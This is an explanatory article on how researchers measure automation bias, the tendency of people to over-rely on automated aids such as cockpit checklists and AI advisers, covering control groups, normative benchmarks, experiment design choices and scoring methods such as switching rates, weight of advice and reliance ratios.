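# Measuring automation bias through perception and behaviour, with control groups and normative benchmarks

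## What automation bias is and why an error rate does not measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. An aid here is any automated system that gives a person an alert, an answer or a recommendation, such as a cockpit alarm or a language model. Much of the early research took place in flight simulators, and later work has found the same tendency among radiologists, pathologists and medical students. Most aids help their users most of the time. The research concerns cases where the aid is wrong and the person follows it despite having the means to notice the error.

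*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes an early experiment in which flight crews handled a simulated engine shutdown using either one of two electronic checklists or the traditional paper one. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the figures that made the experiment well known. The automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, while other cockpit indicators contradicted it. 75% of the pilots with this checklist complied, while 25% of those with a paper checklist shut down the wrong engine. Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on the list, instead of the aircraft itself, to learn the aircraft's state. They drew the same conclusion about crews who performed the steps from memory, without any advice from a machine.

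The aid can account for at most 50 percentage points of the 75% error rate, because a quarter of the pilots made the same mistake with a paper checklist. Some of those 50 points may come from pilots who had sound reasons to believe the aid, so the bias may be smaller still.

### The definition and the two kinds of error

In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term "automation bias" for decisions based on an automated aid's advice instead of a thorough analysis of the available information. Two years later, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described it in *Automation bias* as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a mental shortcut, or "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

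The errors come in two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong advice although contrary evidence was available, as when a driver follows a navigation system into a street marked "no entry". An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert, although the evidence showed that action was needed, as when someone sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spelling checker didn't underline it.

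Both definitions require that contrary evidence was available. A pilot who follows a bad instruction may show automation bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if nothing does. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as available if a person with the expertise of the role could recognise it as contradictory by making their best mental effort. They exclude evidence that exists somewhere in the system but takes unreasonable effort to reach. They also exclude errors made when the operator's workload left no reasonable chance to check.

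### Three explanations of one error

An error count treats all drivers who follow the navigation system's wrong advice into the one-way street alike, though they may have turned for different reasons. One driver might have made the same turn without the system, because the junction is confusing and many visitors get it wrong. Another might have had good reason to follow the system, because it had been right for years, a parked van hid the sign, and nobody stops at every junction to check a map. A third might have had the sign in plain view but either didn't look at it or looked and drove on. Only the third driver neglected evidence worth using.

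A control group helps account for errors that people would have made anyway. Comparable people do the same cases without the aid, and the researcher subtracts their error rate from that of the people who had it to get the excess error. *Automation*, a report by Skitka to NASA from the late 1990s, describes such an experiment with 80 students and a simplified flying task. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce six out of 100 events. Students with the monitor responded correctly to 65% of those six events, compared with 97% for students without it. The report also gives mean counts of missed events, 2.44 out of six against 0.18, which would put the first group nearer 59%. Because the events were identical, general inattention cannot explain the gap. The raw error rate is close to the excess error here because the task was easy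 to do unaided. In the engine experiment, subtracting the control group's error rate removes a third of the raw rate.

A control group cannot distinguish reasonable trust from neglect, because removing the aid removes both. For example, an aid might be right on 95 cases in 100 and a person working alone on 80, with nothing in the cases to show which five the aid got wrong. By following the aid every time, the person makes five errors instead of 20, but their error rate on the five wrong-advice cases is 100%. If those five are no harder than the rest, a control group would get about one of them wrong, so the person's excess error is 80 percentage points even though they show no bias.

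So a measure also needs a normative benchmark, which is what a decision maker would do if they knew the aid's reliability and the consequences of each choice, and made the best use of the information. Skitka built a simple one into the flying task by telling students that their gauges and map were always accurate and that the monitor was not. The right course was therefore to believe the instruments whenever the monitor contradicted them. This happened six times, and students with the monitor followed it in an average of 3.92 cases. That is hard to call reasonable trust, but the benchmark is not entirely clear-cut, because looking at the gauges took attention away from a continuous joystick task. Over all 100 events, the students with the monitor did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it.

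Even if both comparisons point to bias, a person's choice alone does not show whether they looked at the contrary evidence or, if they did, whether they took it in. To find out, researchers need a perceptual record, meaning a record of how the person took in the situation. This record also helps researchers avoid faulting people who did all that could be asked of them, such as a driver who looked for a sign but saw only the van.

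### Shortcut or departure from a norm

Whether the benchmark is optional depends on what a bias is. Jovchevski and colleagues describe the two main philosophical accounts. On the functional account, which they take from Johnson, a bias is an assumption that does not come from the evidence and that narrows the possible conclusions to a manageable number. Biases in this sense are neutral, and people could hardly decide anything without them. On the norm-theoretic account, which they take from Kelly, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, which may concern rationality, morality or good belief.

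A researcher who held the functional account could measure automation bias without a benchmark, by recording how far the aid's output displaces other evidence. The result would describe a habit, which might be a good one for somebody with an excellent aid and little time. On Kelly's account, this researcher has not yet measured a bias, because a bias is a departure from a benchmark and can't be established without one. The departure must also be systematic, which means that it recurs in the same direction over many cases, so a single departure is weak evidence of bias.

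The 1998 definition mixes the two accounts. It refers to a heuristic, which fits the functional account, but it counts only errors. Under this definition, a pilot who never looks at the gauges shows no automation bias as long as the aid makes no mistakes. More recent work leans towards defining automation bias against a norm. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies of people working with AI, describes it as over-reliance, in which people favour automated recommendations over their own judgement even when contradictory and more accurate information is available. The term "over-reliance" presupposes a right amount of reliance, and counting how often people accept wrong advice does not establish what that amount is.

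### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues propose distinguishing two ways of falling short of the benchmark, according to what the person did with evidence that contradicted the aid. In weak automation bias, the person follows the aid without consulting that evidence. In strong automation bias, the person is aware of the evidence but follows the aid anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence, close to complacency (checking an automated system less often than one should), and the strong form as deference, which means treating the aid's judgement as more authoritative than one's own because it comes from the aid.

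Their example of the weak form is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. On simple cases, incorrect advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. Errors rose partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

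For the strong form, they cite Rosbach and colleagues (2025), who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with a conflicting one from the AI. The change improved the estimate 29 times and worsened it 38 times. Rosbach and colleagues counted the 38 as automation bias, about 7% of the assisted estimates.

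Jovchevski and colleagues discuss the objection that the experiment did not control for the experts' confidence. An expert who felt unsure, and whose experience with the AI had been good, may have been rational to defer. If so, strong automation bias covers only cases where people follow the aid while confident that it is wrong, and a sceptic may doubt that anyone does this. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, and that a user's self-confidence may cause excessive trust but is not part of its definition. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, receives a high-risk label from a scoring system, and defers to it despite knowing that the system's data underrepresent people with the applicant's kind of irregular income. Low confidence does not excuse the officer, who had a specific reason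 to distrust the system in this case.

The loan officer is a convincing example because there was a reason for distrust before anyone knew how the loan would turn out. The pathology count identifies no such reason. The 29 improvements and 38 deteriorations came from the same behaviour, so calling only the deteriorations biased makes the label depend on the outcome. A better question is whether switching was a good policy given what the experts could know. With 38 deteriorations against 29 improvements, it looks like a slightly bad one, which is a much milder finding than a 7% rate of bias. An expert's confidence does matter to that question to the extent that it tracks the expert's accuracy, since people who are rightly unsure of themselves gain more from deferring.

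Jovchevski and colleagues have better evidence from a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Players first judged from a partner's past choices whether the partner would cooperate, and then received advice. Among players who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those encouraged to cooperate by advice labelled as coming from an AI. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect. The control group rules out the possibility that these players would have cooperated in any case, and they had already formed a contrary view, so they followed the advice against evidence they already had. Whether 44% is too many still depends on how good the players had reason to think the AI was.

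### Saved effort or excess trust

Psychologists have offered two explanations of why people follow aids in this way. One is that people are "cognitive misers" who think as little as a decision allows, so they accept an aid's output instead of looking for themselves. The rival explanation is that people trust the aid too much, believing it to be better than it is. The two explanations predict different responses to evidence in plain sight. People who are only saving effort should use such evidence, because obtaining it takes no effort, while people who trust the aid too much may see the evidence and still side with the aid.

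Skitka tested this with a written scenario modelled on the 1992 engine experiment. Seventy students read that the flight computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. They then made 18 choices in which the stated reliability of each source varied between 50% and 90%. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students chose the more reliable source. Two further scenarios, involving a car and a nuclear reactor, also showed no overall preference for the computer, although people tended to favour whichever source recommended doing something. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they discount what they have seen.

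This is good evidence that people have no fixed preference for machines. It is weaker evidence against excess trust, because the students had been shown the true reliabilities, and a person who has just read that the computer is right 50% of the time can hardly overestimate it. The flying task is more informative because the students had to form their own impression of the monitor. On average they thought its directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still made errors by following it, even though they underestimated its reliability. However, students who thought it gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds.

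The two explanations may also describe successive steps of one process. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and gave the central role to attention, while Jovchevski and colleagues cite the same review for the view that overtrust produces the bias. Both views can be right if repeated good advice builds trust, which then makes checking seem pointless. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, proposed a loop of this kind.

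### What "perceptual" covers

Manzey and colleagues also examined individual errors in their second experiment, in which 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students had to click on a reading to see it, and the software logged each click. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about which readings they had opened and what these had shown.

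Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed, which is weak automation bias. One had opened them all and could report that they contradicted the aid, but followed it anyway without being able to give a clear reason, which is strong automation bias. The other four fit neither description, because they had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four remembered a nitrogen flow at the standard level when it had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Eleven errors are too few to estimate how common each pattern is, but they show that people can consult evidence without being aware of what it contains.

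Researchers use "perceptual" and "perception" in different ways. Some mean where people look, and others mean what people notice. In questionnaire studies, "perceptions" are usually opinions, such as how hard the task felt or how accurate the aid seemed. Here, a perceptual measure covers what a person looks at, checks and notices, and what the person believes about the aid. Each of these needs a separate record. With only the click log, Manzey and colleagues could not have distinguished the four inattentive students from the one who knew the aid was wrong.

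## Choosing the cases, the aid's errors and the participants

Because Manzey and colleagues had created the fault themselves, they could tell the inattentive students from the one who knowingly followed a wrong diagnosis. A test of automation bias needs cases like this one, where the researcher knows the right answer and participants can find evidence against the aid's advice. It also needs wrong advice scattered among enough correct advice to make the aid worth using. The researcher chooses how often the aid errs, which cases it gets wrong and who takes part, and each choice can greatly change the result.

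### Known answers and reachable evidence

In a simulator, the researcher sets the ground truth (the independently known correct answer), but with real material somebody has to establish it. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Two senior tutors labelled 216 examples of praise, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. The two tutors' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but the tutors still disagreed on some cases, and a participant who sides with one of them against the final label has not clearly made an error. Researchers can drop the disputed cases, but this makes the test easier. Numerical answers need a tolerance, such as the 10% margin around the true count in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment on advice from a language model.

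Participants need a way to find the known correct answer to each case. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had people classify aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of the tail. In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough to tell which it was. In the hardest, one feature was invisible, so participants couldn't detect wrong advice however carefully they looked. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used the same task and left the harder rounds out of their count of automation bias for this reason.

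The same problem arises, less obviously, when the errors come from a real system. The wrong suggestions in the praise experiment came from GPT-4. Participants working without AI misjudged about 30% of all cases, but they misjudged more than half of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. Natural errors are realistic, but they tend to fall on cases that people also find hard, where most users may be unable to recognise the evidence against the suggestion. Researchers can plant errors in any case, but a planted error may be so silly that no real system would make it, and people will then reject it too easily. A reasonable compromise is to collect a real system's wrong answers and keep only those on cases that most people solve unaided.

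### Reliability and workload

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the best-known evidence that the pattern of an aid's errors matters. Forty people worked on a desktop flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. Participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one, a difference that emerged after about 20 minutes.

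A likely explanation is that people get used to a steady aid, even a mediocre one, while changes in its performance draw their attention back to it. In other tasks, too, people made significantly more automation bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues quote. An experimenter who varies the aid's accuracy from block to block, perhaps only to cover more conditions, may therefore suppress the behaviour under study.

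Workload mattered at least as much. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference. A researcher using the same routine could therefore find severe complacency or none by adding or removing a steering task. Many online experiments resemble the single-task condition, because participants see one case at a time and have nothing else to do. Any bias in these experiments needs a different explanation, such as hard cases, short time limits or boredom.

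The extra work must compete with checking for participants' attention but still leave them able to check. One way to test this is to see whether people without the aid can handle the same load, as they could in Skitka's flying task.

### Rare errors and the first failure

Participants in the 1993 experiment met failures repeatedly, while the operator of a good aid may go for months without one. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to that situation by letting the automation fail only once in a session, either early or late. Many participants who had other tasks to do missed the failure, and a late failure was easier to miss than an early one. The design is realistic in that no participant has learned from earlier failures that the automation needs watching, but it yields only one yes-or-no result per participant.

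The realism matters most if people respond to the first failure differently from later ones. Before it, they have no direct experience of the aid being wrong. Afterwards they may check more often, so an average over ten planted errors would understate how readily they follow the first one. Some experiments have found such a first-failure effect and others have not. Mixed results are unsurprising because the effect of order is hard to isolate. People are also less practised and less tired at the first failure, and it may fall on a harder case. A cleaner test varies how many right answers come before the first failure and rotates the cases, so that each case is the first failure for some participants and a later one for others.

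Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared two kinds of first failure. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system with an aid that was correct for several trials. The aid then gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. Both failures hurt performance, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. This shows that wrong and missing advice need separate scores. It is not evidence of a first-failure effect, because no participant faced a second failure of the same kind for comparison.

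The result also doesn't prove that omission errors are mild. When a diagnostic aid offers no diagnosis, users can see that they have to make one themselves. But an alarm that fails is silent, just as a working alarm is when nothing is wrong, so users get no hint that they need to act. Researchers who want to study omission errors need this silent kind of failure.

### How many errors to plant

More wrong-advice cases per person give a more precise estimate of how often people follow wrong advice, but people also learn from them to distrust the aid. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 577 participants, who watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average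 bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

Participants trusted the tool less after more errors, but the effect was fairly small. If the tool's demonstrated success rate carried over to the new diagrams, a participant indifferent to risk should have bid about $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a drop of $0.20. Actual bids fell by $0.06. The comparison is rough, because participants wrote their own instructions to the tool for the new diagrams and may have doubted their own skill. Bids were similar whether the errors fell on easy diagrams (an average of $0.23) or hard ones ($0.25), and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for study designers, who want to put wrong advice on easy cases because participants can most easily find the contrary evidence there.

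A simple calculation shows what each extra error buys. Suppose that people follow wrong advice 30% of the time and a researcher wants to estimate this rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of people needed is

$$N = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2} \cdot \frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

where $p$ is the rate (0.30), $d$ the margin (0.05) and $m$ the number of wrong-advice cases per person. The last term, $\rho$, measures how alike one person's answers are. At 0 they are no more alike than answers from different people, and at 1 a person always responds in the same way. With $\rho$ at 0.2, an assumed value, the numbers come out as follows.

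| Wrong-advice cases per person | People needed | Aid's accuracy in a 20-case session | Cases per person to keep accuracy at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 323 | 95% | 20 |
| 2 | 194 | 90% | 40 |
| 5 | 117 | 75% | 100 |
| 10 | 91 | 50% | 200 |

Showing each person ten errors instead of one reduces the required sample by less than a factor of ten, because one person's answers are correlated. Most of the reduction comes from the first few extra errors. Going from five to ten reduces the sample by only 26 people, and on yes-or-no questions it makes the aid useless in a short session. Showing ten errors while keeping the aid 95% accurate takes 200 cases per person, which is feasible for a radiologist reading images at work but not for a volunteer with 15 minutes. Estimating excess error requires even more people, because the control group's error rate is uncertain too. If that rate is 10% and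 everyone sees one wrong-advice case, the same margin requires 461 people in each group.

Two to five aid errors per person seems a sensible range for most purposes, spread over as long a session as participants will tolerate. The researcher can then report the first error separately and pool it with the others only if the rates are similar. If each person gets only one case with wrong advice, the case should vary between people, because otherwise the result may reflect the peculiarities of that case.

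Researchers also control the order of the errors to protect participants' trust. Chen and colleagues made the first five suggestions correct so that participants would not lose confidence in the AI. The aid was wrong on four cases in every 20. If the first five of a set are all correct, the four errors fall among the other 15, and the aid's accuracy on those is 73%. A participant who relies on the aid because of its good start is reasoning sensibly from a misleading sample, so any judgement of whether that reliance was excessive should account for the order of the errors.

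Horowitz and Kahn went further and randomised whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about as often as right. Participants received feedback only in practice rounds, before any advice appeared, so they had little way to discover this except by comparing the advice with what they saw themselves. This design gives many cases of wrong advice without openly teaching participants to distrust the aid. But the aid they were following deserved no reliance at all, and in some rounds they had first read that it had undergone "extensive testing and training".

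### Difficulty and participants

The aircraft experiment had 9,000 participants in nine countries. They classified each aircraft, received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. With AI advice, people switched answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in hard rounds. People who had got every practice round wrong switched in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for people who had got them all right. Switching rose from 20% among people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% among those with the most.

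These figures measure reliance rather than bias, because they include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Kahn and colleagues looked specifically at wrong advice. In 2025 they gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. On easy rounds where the AI was wrong, their statistical model predicted that cadets would follow its advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. The model adjusts for practice accuracy, attitudes to AI, background in AI, age and sex. The raw rates are lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%, apparently because they are shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

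The gap is large, but it is hard to say what caused it. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, on a task where guessing yields 50%, so many members of the public could make little use of the contrary evidence on the screen. Adjusting for practice accuracy only partly corrects for this, because five rounds are a crude test of skill. Guessing may also have hidden some of the public's susceptibility, because a person whose first answer is wrong has no right answer to abandon. The two groups also differed in nationality and took the test three years apart, during which AI became much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI probably helped, but accept that their design cannot prove it. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference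 to the public, which supports this explanation.

Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, judge the same kinds of cases in the same period. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors erred 66.0% of the time and the Prolific workers 75.5%. Without any AI, the error rates on such cases were 51.6% and 53.6%, so wrong advice added about 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the Prolific workers. But the tutors also rejected more of the right advice, and their overall accuracy with the AI's label was 70%, against 74% for the Prolific workers. The tutors' training seems to have made them more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. If the test had included only wrong-advice cases, the tutors would have appeared to be the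 better users of the aid.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) looked for the same contrast across published experiments in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. By their count, nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant training, such as medical students, but on tasks unlike their real work. Three studies had experts do realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also had experts doing realistic tasks.

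This breakdown adds up to ten studies with bias instead of nine, so the exact counts deserve little weight. Counting studies also ignores their size, and a small experiment with specialists can easily miss a real effect. Task difficulty is another confounder, because most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something already in the record. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to assume that a rate measured on crowd workers applies in a hospital. Expertise doesn't make people immune either, since the flight crews that Mosier and colleagues tested showed bias on a version of their own job.

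### Stakes and pay

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. This is plausible for online work. Suppose that an aid is right 90% of the time, that 30 seconds of checking would raise a worker's accuracy to 95%, and that each correct answer earns a bonus of 10 cents. Checking then earns the worker an extra half a cent per case on average. If the worker could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, those 30 seconds are worth 10 cents, so the bonus would have to reach $2 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. A worker who accepts every recommendation in this experiment may be making a sensible financial decision, and might check carefully if a patient's health were at stake.

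Experimenters can give participants somewhat more reason to answer carefully. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, participants answered each question before and after seeing the advice, and could earn a bonus for accuracy both times. The reasoning was that people have less incentive to engage when the advice arrives with the question, which can inflate over-reliance. Prompts may help as well as money. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which combines a theoretical model of over-reliance with a behavioural experiment, cites evidence that workers judge more accurately when payment comes with a prompt to consider their peers' responses than with payment alone. The West Point cadets received a small amount of course credit for completing the survey, whatever their accuracy, so a bonus for right answers cannot explain their low error rate, though an interest in the kind of work they were training for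 might.

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a paper on designing payments for such experiments, notes that few studies discuss what effect their incentives may have had. Researchers should at least report the pay, the bonus and the time that checking takes. They can also test whether low pay explains why participants follow wrong advice by randomly assigning them a small or a large bonus for accuracy. If participants follow wrong advice much less often when the bonus is large, the low-bonus result mostly reflects that checking wasn't worth the effort for the money. If the rate barely changes, low pay is a poor explanation.

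## Scoring what users do with the advice

When a session ends, the researcher knows the right answer to each case, the aid's advice and the user's final answer. Most researchers also ask the user for a first answer before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 did so.

The many ways of scoring these records can give very different impressions of the same person. Suppose a doctor checks 100 X-rays for fractures, first alone and then with an aid that is right on 80 of them. The doctor's first answers are right on 70 X-rays and the final answers on 79, so the aid has helped overall. But it has also misled the doctor on three X-rays, and most of the common scores make those three hard to find.

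### Agreement and acceptance of wrong advice

The simplest score is the share of final answers that match the advice. The doctor's score is 85%, but 70 of those 85 answers already matched before the doctor saw any advice. A high score alone doesn't show heavy reliance, because two competent judges of the same X-ray will usually give the same answer.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of scores on four medical experiments with 330 clinicians in total. In one, twelve radiologists looked for knee injuries in MRI scans, and their final answers agreed with the AI 71% of the time. In another, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in X-rays and agreed with their AI 72% of the time. But the orthopaedists changed their answers in 24% of cases and the radiologists in only 6%. The radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI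 80%. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have agreed with it on 67% of the scans without seeing its advice.

Agreement is often the only score available outside the laboratory. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be accepting its ratings uncritically, but they might have reached most of the same ratings themselves. Some may also go along with the system to save trouble, because a second person has to validate any change to a rating.

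A researcher who knows the right answers can measure how often users end up with the aid's answer when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found such a score, usually called "over-reliance", in 13 of their 22 experiments. The imaginary doctor ends up with the aid's answer on 13 of the 20 X-rays where the aid is wrong, or 65%. This score doesn't distinguish being misled from being wrong anyway, and the doctor had already misjudged ten of the 13. People who reject all advice also score well, so the researcher needs to measure how often users accept right advice too.

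### Switching and weight of advice

If the user's first answer is recorded, the researcher can count how often the user switched to the advice when the two differed. The doctor disagreed with the aid on 30 X-rays and switched on 15, a rate of 50%. This measure excludes coincidental agreement but doesn't separate good switches from bad ones, and 12 of the doctor's 15 switches corrected a mistake.

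The score also depends on the denominator. Some researchers divide by all cases, which would give the doctor 15%. Across the four medical experiments, clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 7% of all decisions, or roughly a quarter of those in which they had first disagreed with it.

People may also change their minds simply because someone asks them twice. In the MRI experiment, only about half of the changes brought the radiologists into agreement with the AI. Their agreement with it, corrected for chance, was no higher after the advice than before. The 6% rate of change would therefore overstate the AI's influence, which was close to zero.

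For numerical answers, the usual score is the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the aid's:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here $I$ is the initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then settles on 30% after seeing the aid's estimate of 40%, the weight is 0.5. The score captures partial influence, which a count of switches cannot, but it doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The pathologist's weight is 0.5 whether the true share is 20% or 40%. An average weight of 0.5 can also mean either that everyone moved halfway towards the advice or that half the group adopted it and half ignored it.

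The formula has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, and it behaves wildly when they are close. If the aid's estimate were 21% and the pathologist moved to 25%, the weight would be 5. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, which hides both overshooting and moves away from the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used an alternative that stays in range by construction:

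$$\frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

This version ignores direction. If a pathologist starts at 20%, sees the aid's 40% and drops to 10%, the original formula gives −0.5, which correctly shows a move away from the advice. This version gives 0.25, which looks like mild reliance.

### The eight combinations

When a question has two possible answers, the user's first answer, the advice and the user's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares the names that different researchers give these combinations. The table shows two of these naming schemes applied to the imaginary doctor's 100 X-rays.

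| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Doctor's X-rays | Name if the first answer is ignored | Name if the first answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | None |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
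| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | None |

The names in the last column come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Correct self-reliance means keeping a right answer despite wrong advice, and over-reliance means giving up a right answer to follow wrong advice. Correct AI reliance means giving up a wrong answer to follow right advice, and incorrect self-reliance means keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. "Over-reliance" here describes only an outcome. Whether the doctor was unwise to defer on those three X-rays depends on the rational standard for reliance.

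Schemmer and colleagues leave the other four combinations unnamed because the first answer and the advice agree in them. If the doctor sees a fracture, the aid reports a fracture and the doctor's final answer is a fracture, the doctor may have relied on the aid, on their own eyes or on both, and the record would be the same. If the doctor abandons an answer that the aid has confirmed, the doctor has relied on neither the first judgement nor the advice. Questions with more than two answers need extra categories, since the user and the aid can both be wrong and still disagree.

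Two ratios summarise the remaining cases:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}} = \frac{12}{12+8} = 0.60$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{over-reliance}} = \frac{7}{7+3} = 0.70$$

The doctor accepted right advice on 60% of the X-rays where it could correct a mistake, and resisted wrong advice on 70% of those where it could cause one. A perfect user would score 1 on both. Both ratios are necessary because it is easy to raise one while lowering the other. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports an image classification experiment with 126 people in which explanations and confidence scores from the AI increased relative self-reliance but reduced relative AI reliance.

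In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. People who received advice without explanations scored 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.72 on relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues take the 0.72 as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. Read together, however, the two ratios show that these participants could barely tell good advice from bad. They gave up 30% of their wrong answers when the advice was right and 28% of their right answers when it was wrong. Since they had begun with slightly more right answers than wrong ones, their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%.

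Among people who also saw which words had influenced the AI, these rates were 31% for switching away from right answers and 39% for switching away from wrong ones, and accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. So the explanations may have helped people tell right advice from wrong a little better. The low relative AI reliance in both groups is less worrying than it looks, because the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

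The ratios use up data quickly. Of the doctor's 100 X-rays, only ten count towards relative self-reliance. Campagner and colleagues propose an odds ratio that uses every case, dividing the odds of over-reliance by the odds of correct self-reliance. The doctor's is

$$\frac{3/97}{7/93} = 0.41$$

Campagner and colleagues argue that the larger number of cases can make the estimate less uncertain. That gain seems mostly illusory because the other 90 X-rays contain no information about how the doctor responds to wrong advice after a right first answer. They also treat values near or below 1 as no significant sign of automation bias. This is very lenient, since a user reaches 1 only by abandoning half of their right first answers when the advice is wrong.

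They also try to score some of the cases where the user and the aid agree, by asking users how confident they are before and after the advice. They count a rise in confidence as appropriate if the user and the aid are both right, and a fall as appropriate if both are wrong. A change in confidence is decent evidence that the advice had an effect. But agreement is normally a good reason to feel more confident, so users who respond sensibly gain or lose credit depending on whether the shared answer is right, which they can't tell.

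### Negative consultations and the pathology experiment

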